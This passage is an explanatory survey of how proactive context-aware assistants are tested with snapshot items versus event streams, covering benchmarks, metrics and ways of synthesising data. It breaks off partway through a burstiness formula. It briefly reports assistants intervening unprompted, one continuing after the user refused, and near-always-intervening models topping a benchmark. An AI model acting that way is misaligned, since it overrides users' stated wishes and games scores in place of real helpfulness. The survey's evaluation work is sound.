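# Snapshot and event-stream tests of context-aware assistants

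## What a snapshot test and an event-stream test each ask of an assistant

A context-aware assistant is software that uses its user's circumstances, such as the time, the place, the calendar and recent messages, to decide what help to offer. Dey and Abowd, in *Towards a Better Understanding of Context and Context-Awareness*, date the first research on such systems to 1992 and the Olivetti Active Badge, a device that let an office network locate the person wearing it. They define context as any information that characterises the situation of a person, place or object relevant to the interaction between a user and an application. They treat location, identity, time and activity as primary, because a program can use these to look up other facts. They call a system context-aware if it uses context to give the user relevant information or services. This definition is broad enough to include an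 application that only displays the user's surroundings.

Many newer assistants go further and act without a request, and researchers usually call these proactive. *Proactive Computing* (2026) describes systems that infer the user's context, anticipate a need and start to help before anyone asks, such as a phone that prepares relevant information ahead of a meeting. To count as proactive, an assistant must choose whether to speak or stay silent. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a survey of the field by Tang, Cao and colleagues, excludes a timer that the user sets in advance, because the rule has already fixed both the moment and the action. Some consumer products already make this kind of choice. Apple's Reduce Interruptions mode shows only the notifications that might need immediate attention, and Apple's example is a text about an early pickup from daycare.

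Three terms describe the information available to such an assistant. The *device state* is everything it can read at one moment: clock, location, settings, app contents and sensor values. An *event* is a timestamped change that it can observe, such as a message, an app switch or an arrival. An *event stream* is the sequence of events for one user, home or project in time order, including quiet periods. This information gives the assistant only partial knowledge of the user's life. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), which describes an assistant driven by phone notifications, treats device states and events as partial and noisy observations because an app exposes only some of its information.

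### An appointment at the clinic

The following example is invented. A user asks for silence until a medical appointment is over, and eight events follow.

- 13:50: Do Not Disturb goes on.
- 13:58: The user arrives at the clinic.
- 14:06: A group-chat message comes in.
- 14:12: The user misses a call from the child's school.
- 14:13: The school calls a second time and leaves a voicemail: the child is ill and someone must collect them.
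- 14:20: A parcel notice appears.
- 14:31: The user's partner texts that she has the child.
- 14:40: The user leaves the clinic.

The example assumes that the assistant can read the voicemail as text and that one common phone setting is off. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* describes an option that lets calls through a mode such as Do Not Disturb when the same person rings twice or more within three minutes. With that option on, the 14:13 call would have rung aloud in the clinic, leaving the assistant little to decide.

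A *decision point* is a moment at which the assistant must either intervene or stay silent. Each of the eight events in the example is a decision point, but testers can also place decision points at regular time intervals. An *intervention* is any unrequested alert, suggestion or action by the assistant, and an *abstention* is a decision to stay silent. An *opportunity* is a need that an intervention could usefully meet. The afternoon contains one opportunity, because someone has to fetch the child and the user does not know it.

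The *actionable window* of an opportunity opens when there is enough evidence to help and closes when help is no longer useful. Here it runs from 14:13 to 14:31. The missed call at 14:12 could be about a forgotten lunch box, but the voicemail at 14:13 leaves no doubt that help is needed, and the partner's text at 14:31 removes the need. In *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), human annotators mark an intervention as premature if it comes before the useful window and belated if it comes after. By that standard, an alert at 14:12 is premature and one at 14:40 is belated.

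An *episode* is a bounded stretch of activity around one need or task, and a stream contains many episodes. The sick child episode begins with the first missed call and ends with the partner's text, in the middle of a stream that also holds an appointment, a chat and a parcel. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* calls a similar idea an "affair", which is still unfolding across events, applications and days, and distinguishes it from an event, which happened at a particular time.

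### Frozen at 14:13, then played from 13:50

In a snapshot test, the tester picks one moment, shows the assistant the device state and grades a single decision. If the tester picks 14:13, the assistant is given a location at the clinic, Do Not Disturb on, a standing request for silence, an unread chat message, two missed calls from the school and the text of a voicemail. The correct decision is to interrupt with an alert that passes on what the school wants. This takes some judgement, because the assistant has to find the one item that matters and weigh it against an explicit instruction to keep quiet. *Perceive Before Reasoning* (2026) defines its mobile task in much the same way. The model receives a user profile, the device state, information about the outside world and a record of past interaction, and it must return either a sequence of function calls or nothing.

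An event-stream test runs the same afternoon from the beginning. The user needs nothing at 13:50 or 13:58, and the chat message at 14:06 can wait. The missed call at 14:12 is harder to judge. The user asked for quiet and one unexplained call is weak evidence, so the assistant should stay silent but remember the call. When the voicemail arrives a minute later, the assistant should speak. At 14:20 it should stay silent again, because a parcel is not an emergency and the user already knows about the child.

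The assistant needs memory to handle the last two events. At 14:31 it should stay silent and note that the need is gone. If it forgets that text, it may meet the user outside the clinic at 14:40 with directions to the school, even though no child is waiting there. *ProMemAgent* (2026) introduces CPMBench, a benchmark that deliberately includes cases where an event resolves the need before the assistant has to decide whether to act, so the correct response is to do nothing.

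The main difference between the two tests is that the tester chooses the moment in a snapshot test, while the assistant decides when to speak in an event-stream test, even though a replay may require a yes or no at every event. A tester who takes the snapshot at 14:13 has already monitored the events for the assistant. An assistant that would have raised the alarm at all eight events still gets full marks, because it is tested only on the one the tester chose.

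Adding snapshots solves part of this problem. Snapshots at 14:06 and 14:12 would expose an assistant that always raises the alarm. Three snapshots at 14:13, 14:20 and 14:25 could each show a phone whose owner has heard nothing about the child. An alert is the correct answer to each one, but on a stream the same three answers would give the user one useful alert and two repeats. Whether the assistant should stay silent at 14:20 depends on what it did at 14:13, and separate snapshots don't include that unless the tester adds it.

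*StreamVibe* (2026) applies both approaches to the same task for assistants that watch video. Its pointwise evaluation samples moments around known help points, including some that don't call for a response, and tests each decision independently. Its trajectory evaluation runs the model over the whole video and keeps the model's earlier responses in the history, so it also detects repeated responses, missed responses and errors that lead to further errors. An advantage of the pointwise evaluation is that when the tester supplies a correct history, a wrong answer points to the decision itself rather than an earlier mistake.

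A snapshot test can give the assistant as much to read as an event-stream test. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts every task from a fixed snapshot of an emulated Android phone, but for proactive tasks it also gives the assistant a log of the user's earlier actions, with the time and place of each. By default, the assistant gets the whole log, including irrelevant entries. It has to work out from the log, for example, whether this user would want a coffee order, a question or no interruption on arriving at the office in the morning. CPMBench likewise supplies a long timeline of daily life and then tests the assistant on one moment in it.

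An assistant on an event stream may have little history in view. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Memory for Event-Driven LLM Agents*, built one whose record of recent events holds at most 99 earlier events from the previous 72 hours. Anything older affects its decisions only through daily summaries and through habits the system has inferred from them. A snapshot can therefore contain more history than a streaming assistant has available. But the tester assembles the snapshot's history, while a streaming assistant must select what to keep before it is clear what will matter.

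### Four forms of test

Four measures recur in both kinds of test. *Precision* is the share of interventions that were warranted. *Recall* is the share of opportunities that the assistant caught. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The *false positive rate* is the share of moments calling for silence in which the assistant intervened.

Suppose an assistant speaks only at 14:06 and 14:13, and only the second intervention is warranted. Its precision is 50%. It caught the only opportunity, so its recall is 100% and its F1 is about 67%. Seven of the eight events called for silence, and it spoke at one of them, so its false positive rate is about 14%. On the snapshot at 14:13 alone, it would have received a perfect score. These figures also depend on which moments the tester counts, especially on *prevalence*, the share of decision points at which an intervention is warranted.

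Two test designs fall between a single frozen moment and a fully simulated world, and benchmark descriptions do not always make clear which one the benchmark uses.

| Test form | What the assistant sees | What it keeps | Does the world react? | What a tester can score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The device state at one moment, sometimes with a long log | Nothing | No | One decision and the content of the help |
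| Prefix checkpoint | All events up to a chosen moment | Nothing once it has answered | No | One decision per checkpoint, including whether it comes too early or too late |
| Fixed replay | Every event in order | Its memory and its own past decisions | No | Choice of moment, missed needs, false alarms, repeats, use of memory |
| Interactive simulation | Events in order, together with the results of its own actions | Its memory and its own past decisions | Yes | All of the above, plus the consequences of intervening |

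In a *prefix checkpoint test* the assistant gets all events up to a given moment and makes one decision, after which the tester resets everything. The events come from a stream, but the tester still picks the moment. Pei and colleagues use software that, for each checkpoint, returns the simulated apps to their initial state, replays the events up to that point and accepts one response, which may be no action. The model may search emails, databases and files before it answers, but nothing it does affects any other checkpoint. At a 14:20 checkpoint in the clinic example, the assistant would receive six events, ending with a parcel notice. The correct response would be an alert about the child, because nobody has raised it in this version of the afternoon.

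Stepping into a sequence of events adds something to a plain snapshot. *What Could the Agent See at 19:05?* (2026), which describes a system for replaying workplace scenarios, argues that only such a system, and never a static snapshot, can place an always-on agent just after a change and check whether it reacted. That is fair for a snapshot with no history. But a snapshot taken right after a change, like the one at 14:13, comes closer than the paper allows if its timestamps let the assistant tell the new item from the old ones.

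In a *fixed replay* the assistant receives every event in order and keeps its memory, but its actions never change the events. Li and colleagues start each stream with an empty memory, and the assistant makes one final decision about each event before that event enters memory. Their reference labels mark an intervention as correct when an opportunity first becomes actionable, and silence as correct at later events that the same intervention already covers. Under that rule the assistant should stay silent at 14:20 in the replay, although it should intervene at the 14:20 checkpoint, because the assumed past is different even though the phone and the parcel notice are the same.

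A fixed replay is artificial in one respect, because the partner's text arrives at 14:31 whatever the assistant does. In an *interactive simulation*, a simulated user and environment react to the assistant, so later events depend on what it does. After an alert at 14:13, the user might ring the partner, who then texts at 14:18, or might walk out of the clinic at once. If the assistant had already interrupted the user at 14:06 for a group chat, the user might have switched it off and never seen the alert that mattered.

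*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) argues for this form on similar grounds. Repeated interruptions can make a user less willing to accept help later, and a test that ends after one response to a static request cannot measure this effect. The paper's test environment runs for several simulated days, with a clock, working tools and a simulated user whose feedback can change what happens next. The *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) places the assistant on a simulated phone, where it observes the user's actions, incoming notifications and the system's state.

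The reactions in a simulation are only as good as the simulated user, so Tang and colleagues accept comparisons between assistants only within that user model. They sort 13 representative benchmarks and studies by realism. Four use constructed static cases, four replay streams offline, three rely on simulation and two involve real people. Their scale does not include whether an assistant carries memory from one decision to the next, so it cannot by itself distinguish a prefix checkpoint test from a fixed replay.

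Some benchmarks combine the two kinds of test. Chen and colleagues start from a snapshot of a phone, but if the assistant asks for permission to act, a simulated user accepts or refuses, and the assistant must then carry out the action or refrain from it.

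## How snapshot tests are built and what they measure

To build a snapshot item, a tester chooses a situation, fills in the state of the apps and sensors, adds details irrelevant to the decision, attaches a reference decision, and grades one output.

### From a situation to a test item

*From Reactive to Proactive* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) introduces ProVoice-Bench, a set of 1,182 test items for assistants that listen through a phone or earphones. A language model takes a random conversation theme and writes the contents of the user's phone apps around it, including facts that may matter later, such as a meeting time or a dietary restriction. It then writes a scene in which the assistant either should or should not help. Speech software turns the script into audio, and the researchers add echo, background noise and natural pauses. In one of the four tasks, the user contradicts something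 in the phone's records and the assistant should correct the mistake. In another, the user only hints at an intention. The other two use triggers the user set in advance, either a topic of conversation or a sound such as an alarm.

*PersonalHomeBench* (Bharadwaj, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds each of its 1,100 smart-home households in stages. It starts with the residents, assigns appliances, and adds memories of past events and device use. The last stage selects the memories that are relevant to the current situation.

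Some benchmarks include irrelevant details so that not every detail is a hint. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes WAGIBench, which contains 3,477 recordings by people who acted out scripted scenes while wearing smart glasses. Each recording comes with synthetic contents for seven apps, and in 2,621 recordings all of those contents are irrelevant to the user's goal. For the other recordings, the researchers also tested models with only the relevant app contents. Scores rose by as much as 12%, and large models gained less than small ones because they already filtered out more of the irrelevant contents. In KnowU-Bench, Chen and colleagues similarly include advertisements, scam messages and accidental taps, which add roughly 25% to the user's activity log.

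A tester can also start from a normal item and add a fault. In *SmartBench*, Zou, Yan and colleagues (2026) take a record of a home with an air conditioner and a heater and switch both on, which creates a conflict that an assistant should report. For records that cover a stretch of time, they insert, delete, delay or alter a few key events. Each abnormal record has a normal counterpart with the same background, so a model cannot tell from the background which one is abnormal. GPT-5 wrote many of the normal records, and a smaller model checked them. The researchers reviewed 200 of the synthetic records by hand and found 197 acceptable.

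### The reference decision

Nobody in a snapshot asks for help, so the tester needs another way to judge whether help was due. In *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked whether the user would accept the offer. Their benchmark, ProactiveBench, covers coding, writing and daily life. Monitoring software recorded keystrokes, mouse clicks and web pages on real computers, and a language model turned the records into short descriptions of events. The test set has 233 events. A simulation driven by OpenAI's GPT-4o produced another 6,790 for training.

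At time *t* the assistant makes a prediction *P<sub>t</sub>*, which is either a proposed task or nothing (∅). The variable *N<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the user needs help and 0 if not. The benchmark counts the prediction as accepted in two cases:

- *P<sub>t</sub>* ≠ ∅ and the user accepts the proposed task.
- *P<sub>t</sub>* = ∅ and *N<sub>t</sub>* = 0.

A missed need occurs when the assistant stays silent and the user needs help (*N<sub>t</sub>* = 1, *P<sub>t</sub>* = ∅). A false detection occurs when the assistant offers help and the user needs none (*N<sub>t</sub>* = 0, *P<sub>t</sub>* ≠ ∅). Offering the wrong help to a user who needs help fits neither definition, but the scoring also treats it as a false positive because the user rejects the offer.

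Nine language models proposed tasks for each event, the researchers kept five proposals, and three human annotators judged each one. An annotator could accept a proposal, reject it, or reject all of them if the events implied no task. A majority vote decided whether a proposal counted as acceptable. The researchers used 1,640 of the resulting 1,760 entries to train a reward model, which predicts the human verdict, and the other 120 to test it.

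The reward model's judgments matched the human majority in about 92% of the test cases. GPT-4o was a far worse judge: it approved almost any offer and matched the annotators on none of the false detections. The reward model matched them on all of the false detections but on only 80% of the missed needs, so it sometimes approves of an assistant staying silent when people would have faulted it. These errors matter because the reward model, not a person, graded every assistant on the benchmark, and the evidence for its reliability comes from only 120 cases.

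Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ContextAgent*, instead rate how much the user needs help. Each of the 1,000 items in their ContextAgentBench describes what a person wearing smart glasses and earphones sees and hears, along with any phone notifications. Many items add a persona, which gives facts about the person's identity, preferences and past behaviour. Annotators wrote 200 of these items from situations in their own daily lives and scored the need for help from 1 to 5, where 3 or higher means the assistant should help. Language models then expanded the set, and annotators checked the additions. Items also list the tools the assistant should use, such as a bus timetable for someone who has just missed a bus.

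Chen and colleagues base the reference decision on the user's habits. Each of their four invented users has a hidden profile of rules, such as switching off the morning alarm on Friday nights, and the assistant has to infer these rules from the activity log. Every proactive scenario runs for all four users, so the same trigger can require action for one user and silence for another. A program can check this standard reliably, but where no established habit applies, the correct response is silence, even if a real user might have welcomed a new idea.

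### How much history an item contains

The items in ProactiveBench include some history. The instructions tell the model to work out the user's needs from earlier events, and one published grading example lists six events over about three minutes, in which the user searches for remote-working software. The reward model judged silence to be the right response in that example. But the reward model receives only the events and one proposed task, with no separate record of what the assistant proposed earlier.

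Three other published examples cover seven seconds in which the user opens a browser tab, switches to a code editor and does nothing there. The assistant makes an offer each time, and each is rejected. The benchmark counts three independent mistakes, but the user would have experienced one burst of unwanted offers.

Grading each decision separately lets testers use the same labels for every model. If an earlier offer could change the correct answer to a later event, two models that made offers at different times would need different reference answers.

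Of SmartBench's 4,400 items, 2,000 show the state of a home's devices at a single time. Zou and colleagues call the anomalies in these items context-independent, such as a heater and an air conditioner running at the same time. The other 2,400 items are context-dependent, where "context" means a timestamped sequence of device changes, a short household profile and the length of the period. The sequences average about 400 changes, and the longest has 4,732. They can reveal anomalies that a single state cannot, such as a kitchen tap that has run for hours. Both parts of the benchmark are still snapshot tests, because the model receives all of an item's data at once and answers once.

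Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had an accuracy of 66.1% on single states and 57.8% on sequences. Half the items in each group are normal, so random guessing would score 50%. On single states, the model caught 74.0% of the anomalies but also flagged 41.8% of the normal homes. On sequences, it caught 59.0% of the anomalies and flagged 40.0% of the normal sequences. Those rates imply an accuracy of 59.5%, slightly above the 57.8% in the paper's abstract, but either accuracy is poor for a home alarm.

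It is less clear that history caused the drop. Zou and colleagues suggest that longer inputs make the relevant change harder to find, but the two groups of sequences differ in the kinds of anomaly they contain as well as in length. When the researchers compressed 50 long sequences, cutting the text by more than half, accuracy changed by at most four percentage points for seven of the eight models, which gives little support to length as the main cause.

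### Too many interventions

Unneeded help was the most common problem across these benchmarks, but they measure it differently, so the same behaviour can produce different rates. Suppose an assistant faces 100 items, 40 of which call for silence. It speaks 60 times, and 10 of those times are unwarranted. Its false positive rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. Lu and colleagues divide by the number of offers to get their "False-Alarm" figure, which would be about 17%. Yang and colleagues report "false detections" as a share of all items, which would be 10%.

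On ProactiveBench, GPT-4o-mini had a recall of 100%, a precision of 35.3% and a False-Alarm figure of 64.7%. Given its accuracy of 36.1%, it must have made an offer at about 99% of the events. A small model that Lu and colleagues had trained on their own data had the best F1, 66.5%. Training had made its offers more acceptable, but by the same calculation it still made them at about 98% of the events. These models date from 2024, but the result shows that an assistant that hardly ever stays silent can get the top score on a benchmark.

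ProVoice-Bench has roughly as many items where the assistant should speak as items where it should stay silent, and it reports the false positive rate directly. Xu and colleagues ran three of their models with and without written reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Recall, no reasoning | False positive rate, no reasoning | Recall, with reasoning | False positive rate, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
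| Step-Audio-R1 | 94.1% | 86.6% | 87.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 68.7% | 38.2% | 74.2% | 16.9% |
| Mimo-Audio | 49.1% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 28.3% |

Without reasoning, Step-Audio-R1 caught nearly every need because it spoke nearly every time. Xu and colleagues call over-triggering widespread, and it was worst when the user had asked the assistant to listen for a topic. In four of the seven configurations they tested, the assistant spoke in more than half of the recordings where the topic never arose. Reasoning sharply reduced the overall false positive rate for two of the three models, but it raised the rate for all three when the assistant was listening for a sound. Mimo-Audio's rate in that case rose from 10.7% to 53.3%. Overall, Mimo-Audio without reasoning spoke too rarely and missed about half the needs.

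KnowU-Bench found a similar imbalance in 64 proactive tasks, where the assistant may act, ask for permission or stay silent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 84.4% of the easy tasks and 53.1% of the hard ones. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller open model, scored 65.6% on both and came first on the hard tasks. That ranking could easily change, because each group had only 32 tasks and Qwen beat the runner-up, Seed 2.0 Pro, by one task and Claude by four.

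Claude's scores imply 20 failures. According to the paper's breakdown, in 12 of them Claude intervened when it should not have, in four it stayed silent when it should have helped, in three it made errors operating the phone, and in one it carried on after the user had refused. Other models tended to be too cautious. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B stayed silent in 73.7% of the tasks that called for silence, but intervened in only 31.8% of those that called for action.

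An assistant can correctly report that something is wrong in the house but send its owner to the wrong appliance. To measure this, Zou and colleagues compare the devices a model identifies as the cause of a problem with the devices actually responsible. They divide the number of devices in both sets by the number in at least one, so a perfect match scores 1. The best average was 0.49 on single states and 0.37 on sequences.

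### The case for snapshots

Snapshots are easy to run. The items are independent, so a tester can run them in any order or all at once, and can repeat a single item after changing the model. They are also easy to repeat under the same conditions. Chen and colleagues restore the phone to its saved state before each task and set its clock where the time matters. A snapshot can also present a rare emergency without the uneventful weeks around it. Zou and colleagues note that staging a device fault in a real home may require changes to the device's built-in software, whereas editing a record only requires changing a few values.

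In a snapshot test, a tester can change one part of the context and keep the rest fixed. Yang and colleagues removed the personas from training and testing, and the accuracy of their system's decisions about when to help fell from 87.4% to 80.6%. Xu and colleagues removed the phone's contents, and recall on correcting a user's mistaken statements dropped substantially. Both results show that the models were using the removed information. This would be hard to show as directly with live users, because their circumstances vary from day to day.

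Bharadwaj and colleagues use paired changes, one that should alter the answer and one that should not. Changing the date may change a resident's age, for example, but changing the resident's clothes should not. They apply this method to factual questions, but it would work equally well for interventions. In the clinic example, deleting the voicemail from the 14:13 snapshot should change the correct decision from alerting to staying silent, while changing a message in the group chat should have no effect. If a model alerts in every version, it is not responding to the voicemail.

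The strongest reason to use snapshots is that they isolate judgement. The model has all the evidence in front of it, so a wrong answer probably comes from misjudging an event rather than missing or forgetting it. Bharadwaj and colleagues separate these causes by running their tasks twice, once with the full household record in the prompt and once with tools the model must use to find what it needs. A model that succeeds only with the full record has trouble gathering evidence, while one that fails both times has trouble reasoning about it.

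A snapshot test works only if each item contains enough evidence to identify the right answer, which a tester can check with people. In a multiple-choice version of WAGIBench, human raters picked the user's goal from similar alternatives 93% of the time, against 84% for the best model. The raters' success shows that the items contained the necessary clues. But this check covered only items that depend on sight and sound, because people struggled to read through app contents and long histories.

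### What a single decision cannot show

A snapshot cannot test whether an assistant chooses the right moment to act. WAGIBench leaves timing out because it assumes that the user starts every interaction. Veerabadran and colleagues say a test of when to act would need a new dataset with more cases that call for no action. Such cases would show whether a model can stay silent, but not how soon it would speak. In SmartBench, the tap has already been running for hours when the model first sees the record, so an assistant that would have noticed after ten minutes scores the same as one that would have taken all day. Xu and colleagues expect an assistant to interrupt a user who misstates a fact, but their scores don't measure how soon after the mistake it speaks.

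A snapshot test cannot show whether an assistant will repeat an alert, because any record of earlier alerts comes from the tester rather than the assistant's own memory.

The same applies to a need that has lapsed. A snapshot item can contain both the school's voicemail and the partner's later text, and a model that reads them together may well infer that the matter is closed. On a stream, the assistant may have planned a reminder for the end of the appointment before the text arrived, so it has to connect the text to the reminder and cancel it, a step that a snapshot doesn't include because no reminder has been planned.

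The assistant's earlier actions also have no lasting effect. KnowU-Bench comes closest to including one, because it checks whether an assistant stops after a refusal. But the phone then resets, so a coffee order refused on Monday cannot make the assistant more careful on Tuesday. ProactiveBench similarly leaves out lasting effects on the user. When Lu and colleagues let models offer up to three tasks at once and counted the answer as correct if one was acceptable, GPT-4o-mini's precision rose from 35.3% to 65.3%. A real user would have had to read the other suggestions too, and might have read the next alert less carefully.

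## Where event streams come from: recorded user activity and language-model synthesis

Testing an assistant on an event stream requires hours or days of activity. Some researchers record people using their own devices, while others have a language model invent a person and write out that person's days. Recordings show how people really behave, but they don't mark when an assistant should have helped. Synthetic streams can include the right answers because their makers decide them in advance, but their realism depends on how well the model portrays human behaviour.

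### Recording computer use

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang et al., 2026) collected 28,528 events from more than 500 hours of computer use. Volunteers, mostly university students, ran a program called LifeTrace on their machines over a month and could pause it at any time.

LifeTrace takes one screenshot per second and logs the name of the active app and its window title. It starts a new event when the user switches apps, so each event is a stretch of time in one app and window rather than a single change. Events last about a minute on average. Because they are divided by app rather than by task, a student who goes back and forth between a PDF, a browser and an essay produces dozens of events in what is really one episode.

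The researchers then clean the record by dropping events shorter than three seconds, reviewing those longer than an hour, and requiring at least one valid screenshot for each event. They also remove duplicate screenshots by comparing SHA-256 hashes, which are short codes computed from each file's contents. This catches only exact copies, so two screenshots that differ only in the time on the screen's clock both stay. Tang and colleagues argue that events under three seconds rarely contain a meaningful exchange with a language model. But dropping them makes the data less suitable for stream tests, because a user can glance at a message in two seconds, and an assistant may need to know that the user has seen it.

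Privacy filtering starts during recording, when the software screens out sensitive apps such as banking and medical ones. The stored screenshots then go through three stages:

1. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, searches every image for names, phone numbers, passwords, faces and similar details, and recommends keeping, blurring or deleting it.
2. Volunteers look through the images that the model would keep and make the final decision on each.
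3. Fixed rules search for patterns such as email addresses and ID numbers. If several screenshots in an event are gone, the rules also trigger a second look at their neighbours.

The pipeline permanently deletes high-risk screenshots and replaces each with a short description of the scene. The second stage covers only images the model recommends keeping, so a harmless screenshot that the model wrongly marks for deletion is probably lost.

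Qwen3-VL-Plus also labels the events. For each one, it receives up to six screenshots (the first three and the last three), some of the text on them, the app name, the window title and the duration. It decides whether the user was using a language model, such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek, and if so, copies out the conversation. It found language-model use in 7,222 events, about a quarter of the total. The paper reports an annotation success rate of 97.6% and cites a manual inspection of 100 random events. A sample of 100 can only give a whole-number percentage, so the rate presumably comes from a larger count that the sample only confirmed.

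### What a request to a chatbot reveals

ProAgentBench treats help as due when the user turned to a language model. This label is easy to collect and reflects a choice the user actually made. Testers can also compare the assistant's offer with the user's own question. Because the recording is continuous, it also preserves what led up to each request. Tang and colleagues searched the ten minutes before each request for the screenshots that most resembled the conversation. Most came shortly before the request, but some came several minutes earlier, so a benchmark that kept only the last screen would lose part of the evidence.

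The moment of the request is still not necessarily when the user would have welcomed an interruption. Someone may struggle with a spreadsheet for 20 minutes before asking, so help was due long before the labeled moment. Someone else may open a chatbot out of habit to check a fact, and a pop-up one second earlier would have been in the way. Information lookup and general-knowledge questions make up more than half of the recorded requests, and many of the users who made them may not have wanted their requests anticipated.

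The label also misses every need that the user does not know about. The patient in the clinic example never opens a chatbot, so this method would mark the whole afternoon as a time when the assistant should stay silent, including the minute when the school leaves its voicemail. An assistant that alerted the patient at 14:13 would lose marks for it. The label can be used to test whether an assistant can predict requests, which is a useful skill in office software but a narrower one than noticing what the user has missed.

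Human annotators can look for such needs afterwards. Li and colleagues had three people label every event in streams from existing recordings of physical activity, homes and software projects. This replaces the user's behaviour with an outsider's opinion of what would have helped.

### Asking phone users what they intend

A third kind of label comes from asking the user on the spot. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses anonymised logs from 90 participants, supplied by a smartphone manufacturer and covering 1 March to 29 April 2024. Whenever a participant switched apps, the recorder opened a dialog box for a short description of what they wanted to do. It then logged screenshots, taps, typing and swipes until the next switch. Each segment is therefore labelled with the user's stated purpose, such as ordering a latte without ice through a delivery app. Before release, a screening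 step removes private details from these statements and rewrites them as short task descriptions.

These labels give more information about the user's aims than a chatbot query does, but they don't show when to interrupt. Yan and colleagues don't include timing in their benchmark, and their prototype simply shows its suggestion when the phone wakes up.

The method may also change the behaviour it records, since having to explain every app switch gives people a reason to switch less. Participants turned the recorder on and off themselves. The recorded part of the dataset contains 13,149 intentions, or about 2.4 per person per day if all 90 participants took part for the full 60 days. Most people switch apps far more often than that, so the logs probably cover only fragments of the day and omit most of the quiet periods that a stream test needs. Readers also can't check whom the participants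 represent, because the manufacturer withheld their age, gender and technical background.

Recorded intentions make up only 18% of Act2Intention. A language model wrote the other 59,362.

### Writing a stream with a language model

Privacy is one reason to synthesise event streams, because real phone logs are too sensitive to collect and release easily with detailed descriptions of their owners. *LogToPersona* (2026), which tests whether a model can infer a person's traits from phone activity, instead uses a 24-hour log for each of 1,600 invented people. Most synthesis pipelines begin with a persona, fill that person's device with data, generate events and check the result.

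The persona fixes facts such as a job, a family and habits, and later steps must be consistent with them. Without a check, a language model tends to generate similar personas. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026), which synthesises life on a personal computer day by day, therefore uses a second prompt to judge whether each new persona differs enough from the existing ones. Yan and colleagues started from real behaviour. They had a model summarise each participant's history as a persona, then used those personas to generate more.

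The next step is to create the initial device state, because an assistant cannot be tested on an empty inbox. *SentinelBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that monitor apps over long periods, gives each of its 100 invented people a consistent identity across ten simulated apps and stocks the email app with 260 messages. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the technical report on a model that runs on the user's own device, describes filling apps in order of dependency, so that any contact mentioned in an email already exists.

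Methods for generating the events differ in how far ahead they plan. The simplest is to write a timeline for one day and expand it into a log, as *LogToPersona* does. In *LifeBench* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, a model chooses up to ten plots from a list of about 50, in areas such as health, finance and family, and writes events for them month by month. It then splits each event into smaller ones until each lasts less than a day. In *Agent World Model in the Wild*, the planner must read the files and databases left by the previous day before it plans the next one. This should reduce contradictions, such as an event that uses a document deleted the day before.

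Automatic checks then look for contradictions. Yan and colleagues used two filters. In the first, a language model, DeepSeek-R1, reconstructed the persona from each generated sequence of intentions. They discarded the sequence if the cosine similarity between the reconstructed and original personas was below 0.7 (1 means the same direction in a numerical representation of meaning). This removed 5,430 of 73,640 intentions. In the second, a software agent carried out the remaining intentions on emulated phones, and DeepSeek-R1 judged from the recorded steps and the final screen whether each attempt had succeeded. This removed another 8,848.

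The persona filter improves consistency, but it also favours sequences in which people behave in character. A parent's phone activity may look very different on the day a child falls ill, and that sequence is more likely to fail the check, even though an assistant would often be most useful on an unusual day.

In the human audit, ten students rated 30 segments from each part of the dataset for realism on a five-point scale, without knowing which were real. The recorded segments averaged 4.19. Synthetic segments based on real participants' personas averaged 3.91, and those based on generated personas averaged 3.55. Yan and colleagues rightly call this a limited sanity check. The raters also judged only short segments, so their scores are weak evidence of whether the pace of a whole week is believable.

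### How ProEvent builds its chats

*PROEVENT* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) tests whether an assistant can keep a user's timetable up to date by reading the user's chats. The pipeline generates the answers before any of the conversation. The paper uses "event" to mean a planned activity, which is called an appointment here to distinguish it from the messages in the stream.

The process begins with 56 contact profiles, each with a name, a role and the kinds of appointment that person would plan, such as a project meeting for a colleague. The pipeline then creates a *scheduling trajectory*, a record of the true state of every appointment at each step. To do this, the pipeline starts with one appointment and repeatedly picks a random change to its time, place or participants. A change can be a simple edit, a reference to another appointment ("the same room as last time") or the removal of a detail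 to be settled later. Some proposed changes fail, as in real negotiations. After the trajectory is created, a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, writes messages that fit it.

Next, the researchers add distractions: irrelevant messages within a chat, entire chats about other matters, and extra appointments in the timetable. Some distracting messages are about plans that don't involve the user or that never happen. Finally, the pipeline merges several chats and cuts them into fixed time windows. It obtains the correct response for each window by comparing the timetable at the window's start and end.

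Suppose a friend proposes dinner on Friday at 19:00, moves it to 20:00 and later cancels. If the three messages fall into separate windows, the assistant should add the dinner to the timetable, then change it, then delete it. If all three fall into one window, the assistant should do nothing, because the timetable is the same before and after. The reference answers follow from the trajectory, so no annotator has to guess what the user wanted.

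The resulting benchmark has 1,249 chats. Rules checked that the operations could run in order, that the speakers matched the participants and that the details agreed with the messages. Many of the failures may have been false alarms, since the rules rely largely on exact string matching and can reject "the conference room on the third floor" when the record has "Conference Room, Third Floor". Two annotators then examined the cases that failed and kept only those that both judged correct. This recovers good cases that the rules wrongly rejected, but it doesn't include a human check of the cases that passed.

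To test realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 pairs of messages, one from ProEvent and one from an established dialogue dataset, and it had trouble identifying the synthetic one. They also reworded 50 test cases by hand without changing the meaning of any message. The assistant's output changed in six cases, compared with eight when the original cases were rerun, so wording alone seems to matter little. Neither test shows that the plans develop realistically, because the hand-written versions kept the same plots. Li, Pan and Wang concede that their chats remain structured and repetitive, and that each appointment is settled within a single chat, while real groups often plan across several.

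### Bursts and long silences

Timing is harder to fake than wording. People often ask a chatbot several questions within a few minutes and then none for hours. Tang and colleagues measure this pattern with a *burstiness* score, B, computed from the gaps between one user request and the next:

B = (s − m) / (s + m)

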